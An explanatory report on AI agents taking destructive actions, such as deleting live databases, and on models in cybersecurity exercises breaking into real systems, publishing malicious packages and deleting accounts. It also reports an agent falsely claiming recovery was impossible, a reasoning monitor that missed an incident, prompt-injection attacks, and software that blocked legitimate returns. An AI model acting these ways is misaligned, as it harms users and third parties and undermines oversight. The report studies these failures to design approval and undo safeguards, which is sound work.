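In late July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure. The fullest account is a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ["The database is destroyed. I am to blame": how an AI reported its mistake]. The agent ran a command called "migrate diff", whose name suggests a harmless comparison. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, and the agent gave it the address of the live one.

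*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrongly treated a live database as disposable. The agent used it as the shadow database for Prisma, a tool that wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from a folder of outdated instructions. The instructions did not mention two of the tables, so those two were lost entirely.

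Comparing the two addresses would have exposed the error, because the disposable "shadow" database should never have the same address as the live one. Newer versions of Prisma don't use a shadow database. They also store a version marker in each database and refuse to apply a change planned for a different version. Madden, writing for Prisma, argues that losses like this are failures of tools, not agents. That is only partly right here, because although the tool should not have been able to wipe a live database silently, the agent supplied the address.

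Within minutes the agent stopped and told the developer what it had done, which is much better than making a false claim about recovery. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. It dates the incident to 28 July. One of the reports it collects gives early August, which cannot be right because Antipov's article appeared on 30 July. All these accounts are based on one developer's posts.

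Hosting companies have recovered data for several users whose AI agents deleted it. In March 2026, an agent trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake deleted the whole production database of DataTalks.Club, a site that runs courses. Amazon's cloud service restored it within about a day, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. An agent cannot count on the hosting company having a copy when it decides whether an action is reversible.

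### The simulation that was real

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The instructions also did not list which systems were in bounds. The incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

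The three incidents that Anthropic studied closely resemble the three kinds of error:

- Claude Mythos 5 started in an environment that really was simulated. It carried that belief onto the real internet, where it was no longer true, and published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.
- An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and broke into unrelated systems.
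- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, downloaded user data and deleted an account.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the exercise did not work.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic originally said the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. Two months later, the company withdrew much of this explanation. It now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and that they were reckless about possible harm.

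Anthropic found evidence of biased reading when it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of tool output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly described new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. For the research model, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31% in the period when it was testing its surroundings.

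Part of this gap may be justified, because the separate copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, and a model that has read it has good reason to start out sceptical. But the instruction cannot explain why Mythos 5 changed its answers as the evidence accumulated. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility about 88% of the time shortly after it committed to its plan, but only about 15% of the time some 180 actions later.

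Bayes' rule shows why explaining evidence away is a mistake. Suppose a model starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that its surroundings are real, then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds should rise by a factor of 1,024, which brings the probability to about 91%. If the model instead dismisses each sign because a good simulation would look the same, its estimate stays at 1% however many signs appear.

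Even a small chance that its target was real should have stopped Mythos 5. In the transcript, Anthropic asked it for that probability, and it answered 5%. Asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5 a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most. If harming a real company is 100 times worse than abandoning an exercise, then under the threshold formula the model should stop once the probability reaches about 1%. Its first answer was well above that threshold, and its second was at best close to it.

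### Experiments that changed the evidence

Anthropic also tested whether clearer information would have changed what the models did. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited the text just before it, and let the model continue from there many times. Another AI model then graded the results.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real, just before it committed to its plan | It noted that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before, at around 45% |
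| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | It backed off in 0% of runs, down from 5.5% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It backed off in every run |
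| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | It still engaged the company's system in 67% of runs, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so more proof of that made no difference, but information about permission made a large difference. In re-runs of key moments, however, its reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorization only 1.5% of the time.

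Checking again did not reliably help either, since it works only if the agent is prepared to find that it was wrong. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. The research model tested this at length, but when Anthropic replayed that part, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

The research model eventually noticed that its justification no longer held. It recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped. This was apparently luck, because in re-runs from the same point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If it tended to make the same choice each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

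Another experiment measured how long an instruction continues to affect a model's behavior. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 read, it stopped at once in 90% of runs. This fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Yue's agent had lost its instruction altogether, but here the reminder's effect weakened while the text was still in the model's context.

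Offering the research model an acceptable way to stop also made a difference. When the instructions allowed it to end a faulty exercise without penalty by giving a valid reason, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. At the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns in only 40% of runs. The offer worked better before the model had put effort into another approach.

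These experiments have weaknesses. The edited text may have looked artificial, the models may have been continuing bad behaviour already in the transcripts, and the researchers could not check every grade by hand. Anthropic was also examining its own products, although METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the same incidents. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

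In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result does not establish what they would do on the real internet.

### What an agent's own explanation can show

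Crane published the agent's account as a written confession, and many readers took it as one. But a model generates an explanation like this after the event, from the session record and the question it was asked. The explanation can still provide leads, because investigators can check the logs for any command, file or token the agent names. A claim that the agent guessed or panicked is much harder to check, and it may not describe the process that produced the action.

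When Anthropic questioned the models about their actions, the answers depended heavily on the question. When asked whether it was authorized to access the real company's system, Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. An agent's confession under pointed questioning therefore does not show that it knew its actions were wrong when it took them.

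Anthropic gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 transcripts of other models' incidents as if the actions were their own, and asked whether the reasoning was biased. They answered yes nearly every time. Since they had not taken those actions, their answers must have come from reading the text, as any careful reader's could.

The case of Replit's agent shows the danger of trusting such accounts. TechTarget reports that Lemkin was already complaining on 17 July, the day before the public posts about the deletion, that the agent was inventing data and reports. Even so, he almost believed the agent's false claim that recovery was impossible. That claim was easy to test by trying the rollback.

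Text that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. The company also used tools that translate models' internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools detected a signal that the surroundings were real. The tools' output is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts.

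### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Public incident reports can't show how often agents fail, because they give neither the total number of failures nor the number of opportunities for failure. Nobody knows how many times agents handled a live database in July 2026 without trouble. People post about spectacular losses more than small ones, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet. Counting reports would also count some failures several times, since the AI Incident Database lists three reports for the July deletion. Comparing agents with people would require the same figures for human mistakes, such as the customer's deletion of the wrong Railway volume.

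In Anthropic's assessment, the rate of serious break-ins depends on which runs are counted. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs with a serious break-in, or one in 69 million, but in nearly all of those transcripts the model had no chance to do anything similar. An earlier search of about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which the model might have reached the internet found six such runs, or one in 23,500. In the scenario that Anthropic built to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident, the same model was willing to do severe harm about four times in five.

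## Deciding which AI agent actions must wait for approval

The agents that deleted live databases did not ask anyone first. Making an agent ask before every action is a poor remedy, because people stop reading the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long did roughly this by default for commands and file changes.

### Why people approve dangerous commands

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and, during each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

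If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, then by Bayes' rule an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only 1.12. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own code, since a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. Even so, they caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as the requests added up, as one would expect if they were getting used to clicking "yes".

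Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so also requiring a person's approval would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

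Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning cannot sway it towards a bad decision.

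Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste, but the difference suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial questions than to many small ones.

Experienced users rely less on approvals and more on interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and that people need to be able to step in when it matters. That is reasonable for work that takes an hour, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone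 to interrupt.

An agent has to stop for approval before it takes an irreversible action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) makes the same point about payments and sent messages, where a checkpoint afterwards comes too late. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Only 6 clearly showed where the checkpoints were, and only 2 clearly showed how to recover from a mistake. Developers may have controls that they don't describe, but Shi and DiFranzo had picked unusually detailed documents.

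### How often agents do something irreversible

If irreversible actions are rare, an agent can ask for approval before each one without wearing people out. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude judged each call from the surrounding instructions and conversation, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

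The estimate is rough. Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons, although they checked the method against internal data where they could. Claude judged single calls, so a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps would not count. Claude also could not always tell a real payment from a simulated one. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in one task, which lowers the percentage. Agents in finance or customer service probably take irreversible actions more often.

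Even if few calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and they were spread randomly across tasks, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster, though, so that many tasks have none and some consist mostly of them.

### Five classes of action

An agent's software has to identify which tool calls must wait for approval. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi proposed a scale of five "Reversibility Classes" and published software that assigns a class to each tool call before it runs.

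| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a row in a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
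| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing someone's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission |

A call's class depends on both the tool and the arguments the agent supplies. Each tool starts in the class of its worst possible effect, and a rule can lower this for a narrowly defined harmless use, such as asking a file editor only to preview a change. The rules have to be narrow because a call can look harmless when it isn't. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. The software assigns R4 to any tool it does not recognise.

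Saving the earlier state can also lower a call's class, unless the call is a disclosure. The organisation running the agent must declare what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The software then requires confirmation that the copy exists before the call goes ahead. If saving fails, the call returns to its original class.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. The standard lets toolmakers attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi could compare the hints with their own labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118 of them. An agent that relied on the hints would have skipped approval for 20 tools that need it according to the labels, and requested approval for 41 that don't.

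The labels may be wrong too, since about half of Sufi's AI-assisted ratings differed from them. The AI also made mistakes in its proposals, such as classing a browser search tool as harmless although it could write to a file.

To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two sets of test tasks. In some runs, an attacker had planted malicious instructions in text the agent read. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks.

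| Rule for asking | Harmful actions it would have stopped, out of 29 | Approvals in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes | 29 | 1,904 |

In the replay, using five classes instead of two stopped 11 more attacks and required only nine more approvals. One extra rule, which covers web requests made after the agent has read data, accounted for all 11. Fetching a page can leak information because the agent can put that information in the web address. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web requests as ordinary reading, the number of attacks stopped fell back to 18. The replay is therefore good evidence for watching web requests, but it provides little evidence about whether five classes work better than two.

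In the harmless runs, the software would also have requested approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22%, far above Anthropic's 0.8%. It requests approval for compensable actions as well as irreversible ones, and many of the test tasks were customer service jobs that involve changing bookings and orders.

### Searching for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe software that searches for a sequence of actions that would restore the earlier state, instead of looking up a label. It works like this:

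1. For each tool, a person records in advance which other tools reverse it, under what conditions and at what loss.
2. Before a call runs, the software looks for a sequence of these reversals that is possible given what is currently in the database.
3. It scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal, or one whose conditions hold, gets the score that reflects the author's confidence in it. A partial reversal loses some of that score. A step that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, gets 0.
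4. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. The software refuses the call if that is below 0.80 or if it finds no sequence.

Suppose the author is 90% confident that cancelling reverses a booking and counts the cancellation fee as a 5% loss. The step scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the agent may book. If the same plan also emails the passenger, the score drops to 0 and the software blocks the plan.

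Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six fairly small models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On a scale from 0 to 1, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, but most models did worse on the shop tasks, where the software kept blocking returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to ask for.

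The search for reversals may not have helped even on the airline tasks. A version that couldn't find any, and so refused nearly every change, gained about as much as the full version (0.087 points against 0.080). The scores also measure completed tasks, not how much harm was prevented.

POLAR's results in the shop show why an agent should usually ask before taking an irreversible action rather than refuse it. A customer who asks for a return wants it even though the shop can't cleanly undo it. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the customer to confirm, but they withheld its results because their records conflicted. POLAR may be most useful for showing an approver a proposed way to undo the action. Neither POLAR nor the Reversibility Classes software tests whether the proposed method works.

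### What undo cannot reach

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed at Amazon, that saves the old contents of a file before an agent's file tools change it. The system can restore the files but can't undo anything that has left the computer, such as a web request or code sent to a shared server. If the agent has published a password, for example, the password's owner has to change it.

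Payments are similar, because a refund depends on the recipient and does not change the fact that a bill went unpaid in the meantime. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, Kaffes also points out that people may take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake, and advises organisations to record what changed, which agent changed it and who relied on the change next.

Knowing who relied on a change helps protect their work when someone undoes it. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased a colleague's later edit all eight times. Merging the versions instead kept the colleague's edit if it was in a different paragraph, and left the decision to a person if both edits had changed the same line. In another test, a colleague added work to a code project after the agent had, and the usual undo command removed the colleague's work from the current version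 instead of the agent's.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on the browser. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also try to teach models to stop and ask on their own. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and control side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

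In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to ask when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous. It also wants Claude to comply with a request to pause or stop if it really comes from Anthropic, and to voice any disagreement instead of ignoring the request.

Anthropic's rules for its auto mode classifier are more specific about destructive actions. Anything the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. If a user says "clean up old branches", the agent must not delete a batch of shared branches, because the user may have meant only their local copies. If a user says "cancel my job", the agent must not pick the job with the most similar name. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives information about the work at risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems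 themselves.

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure helps only if the model notices that it might be wrong. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not stop to ask, though it later wrote that it had guessed. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is some evidence that models ask more when they should. Anthropic adds that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

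### Deleting idle servers

Suppose a company with 2,000 servers tells an agent to delete any that have been idle for 30 days. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment.

The agent first needs a definition of "idle". If it means that nobody has logged in for 30 days, 100 servers qualify each month, of which 80 are abandoned and 20 are still needed. Of those 20, 12 work without logins, as a payroll server might, 5 run a job once a quarter, and 3 only hold records for an audit. The agent should show its definition to the person who gave the instruction, because a mistake in it affects every deletion. If an administrator instead reviewed each deletion and caught 13.6% of the mistakes, they would still approve deleting about 17 of the 20 needed servers.

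Network records kept outside the servers provide a second source. If they go back 30 days and reveal 11 of the 12 servers that work without logins, 89 candidates remain, nine of which are still needed. The network records also help if the program that records logins breaks, because they will still show traffic when all 2,000 servers look idle. The agent should also halt if its list is much longer than usual.

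The agent then notifies the owners and, a few days later, shuts the 89 servers down without deleting them. Administrators call this a "scream test" because anyone who needs a server will complain. They can then have it running again within minutes. The agent must first check that the shutdown is reversible, since some cloud servers have temporary disks that lose their contents when the server stops.

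The delay formula assumes that a false signal may end at any moment. That assumption doesn't fit a job that runs on a fixed date, so the calendar is a better guide to how long to wait. A wait of 95 days covers a quarterly job. If people notice 90% of the six missing servers that do any work, an average of 0.6 servers remain unnoticed, in addition to the three audit servers.

Nobody will miss an audit server during the wait, so the agent has to ask the owner before deleting it. The agent asks for consent if the company's inventory lists financial or legal records on a server, or gives no clear purpose for it. If the owner doesn't reply, the server stays. For other servers, the agent treats silence as agreement, since the owners have had three months to object. Suppose the agent has to ask about 15 servers a month, including all three audit servers, and owners refuse eight out of ten wrong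 deletions.

Before deleting a server, the agent takes a snapshot, which is a full copy of the server's disks. The company keeps the snapshot for a year in an account where the agent cannot delete anything. Staff regularly restore a few snapshots to check that they work. If 95% of the restorations people need succeed, the company permanently loses about one needed server every 17 months, or 0.06 a month.

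| Design | Approvals a month | Needed servers deleted a month | Needed servers lost for good a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete after 30 days without a login | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| The same, with an administrator approving each deletion | 100 | 17 | 17 |
| Check network records instead | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Also shut down and wait 95 days | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Also ask owners about the riskiest 15 | 15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
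| Also keep a snapshot | 15 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

Deletion is irreversible for everything the snapshot does not cover. Just before deleting a server, the agent must check again that it is the right one, that it is still shut down, that nobody has marked it to be kept, and that the snapshot is complete. An agent that worked from its original list would delete the five or so servers that people had restarted, defeating the purpose of the 95-day wait. Ideally, the check and the deletion are a single command, so that nothing can change in between.

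Either the server's owner or the administrator on duty can stop the deletion alone, by restarting the server or marking it "keep". The agent has no permission to remove the mark. The administrator can also cancel the agent's access key, which works even if the agent is not reading its messages. After a deletion, the same administrator is responsible for restoring the snapshot if someone needs it.

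The result depends only partly on people paying attention. If owners caught just 13.6% of the wrong deletions, as the testers did, about 3.2 needed servers would be deleted each month and the company would permanently lose one about every six months. One drawback of a snapshot is that it preserves any personal data the company was supposed to erase.

### Whether approvals cancel the benefit

People use agents to avoid supervising the work, so every approval reduces that benefit. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be partly because the keenest developers adopted it first. An agent working overnight may wait hours for someone to answer a question that takes ten seconds.

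In the server example, the company loses little by waiting to delete servers. Suppose a running server costs $100 a month, a stopped one $10 and a snapshot $2. Shutting a server down is reversible and immediately saves $90 of the $98 a month that replacing it with a snapshot would save. Keeping the 80 abandoned servers stopped for 95 days costs about $2,000 more than keeping only snapshots of them. The wait prevents about 5.4 wrong deletions, so it saves money if each would cost more than about $375.

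Eisenach and colleagues found that forbidding risky actions reduced an agent's success on 37 computing tasks much more than having those actions reviewed. The agent solved 27.0% of the tasks within three attempts when it had only tools whose effects could be undone or were limited in advance, compared with 41.7% when it could also run any command without review. Having a second AI model review those commands made no clear difference to the success rate but added about 85% more model calls. Only commands on which the two models failed to agree would have gone to a person, and these made up 2.4% of the reviewed commands, or about 0.6% of all tool calls.

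Few actions need approval only if the rule for asking is narrow. For an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day, Anthropic's 0.8% would mean 8 requests. The 22% in Waghmare and Sufi's replay would mean about 220, and people would soon stop reading them.

Requiring approval for every irreversible action is least practical for agents whose whole job is irreversible, such as paying invoices or answering customers. Approving every payment would hand the work back to a person, who would probably approve nearly all of them. A better option is to approve limits in advance. The agent might be allowed to pay existing suppliers up to $200 at a time and $2,000 a day in total, so a daily check would find any error before it costs more than $2,000. Limits work less well for messages, because an agent that may write only to existing customers can still send one customer another's file.
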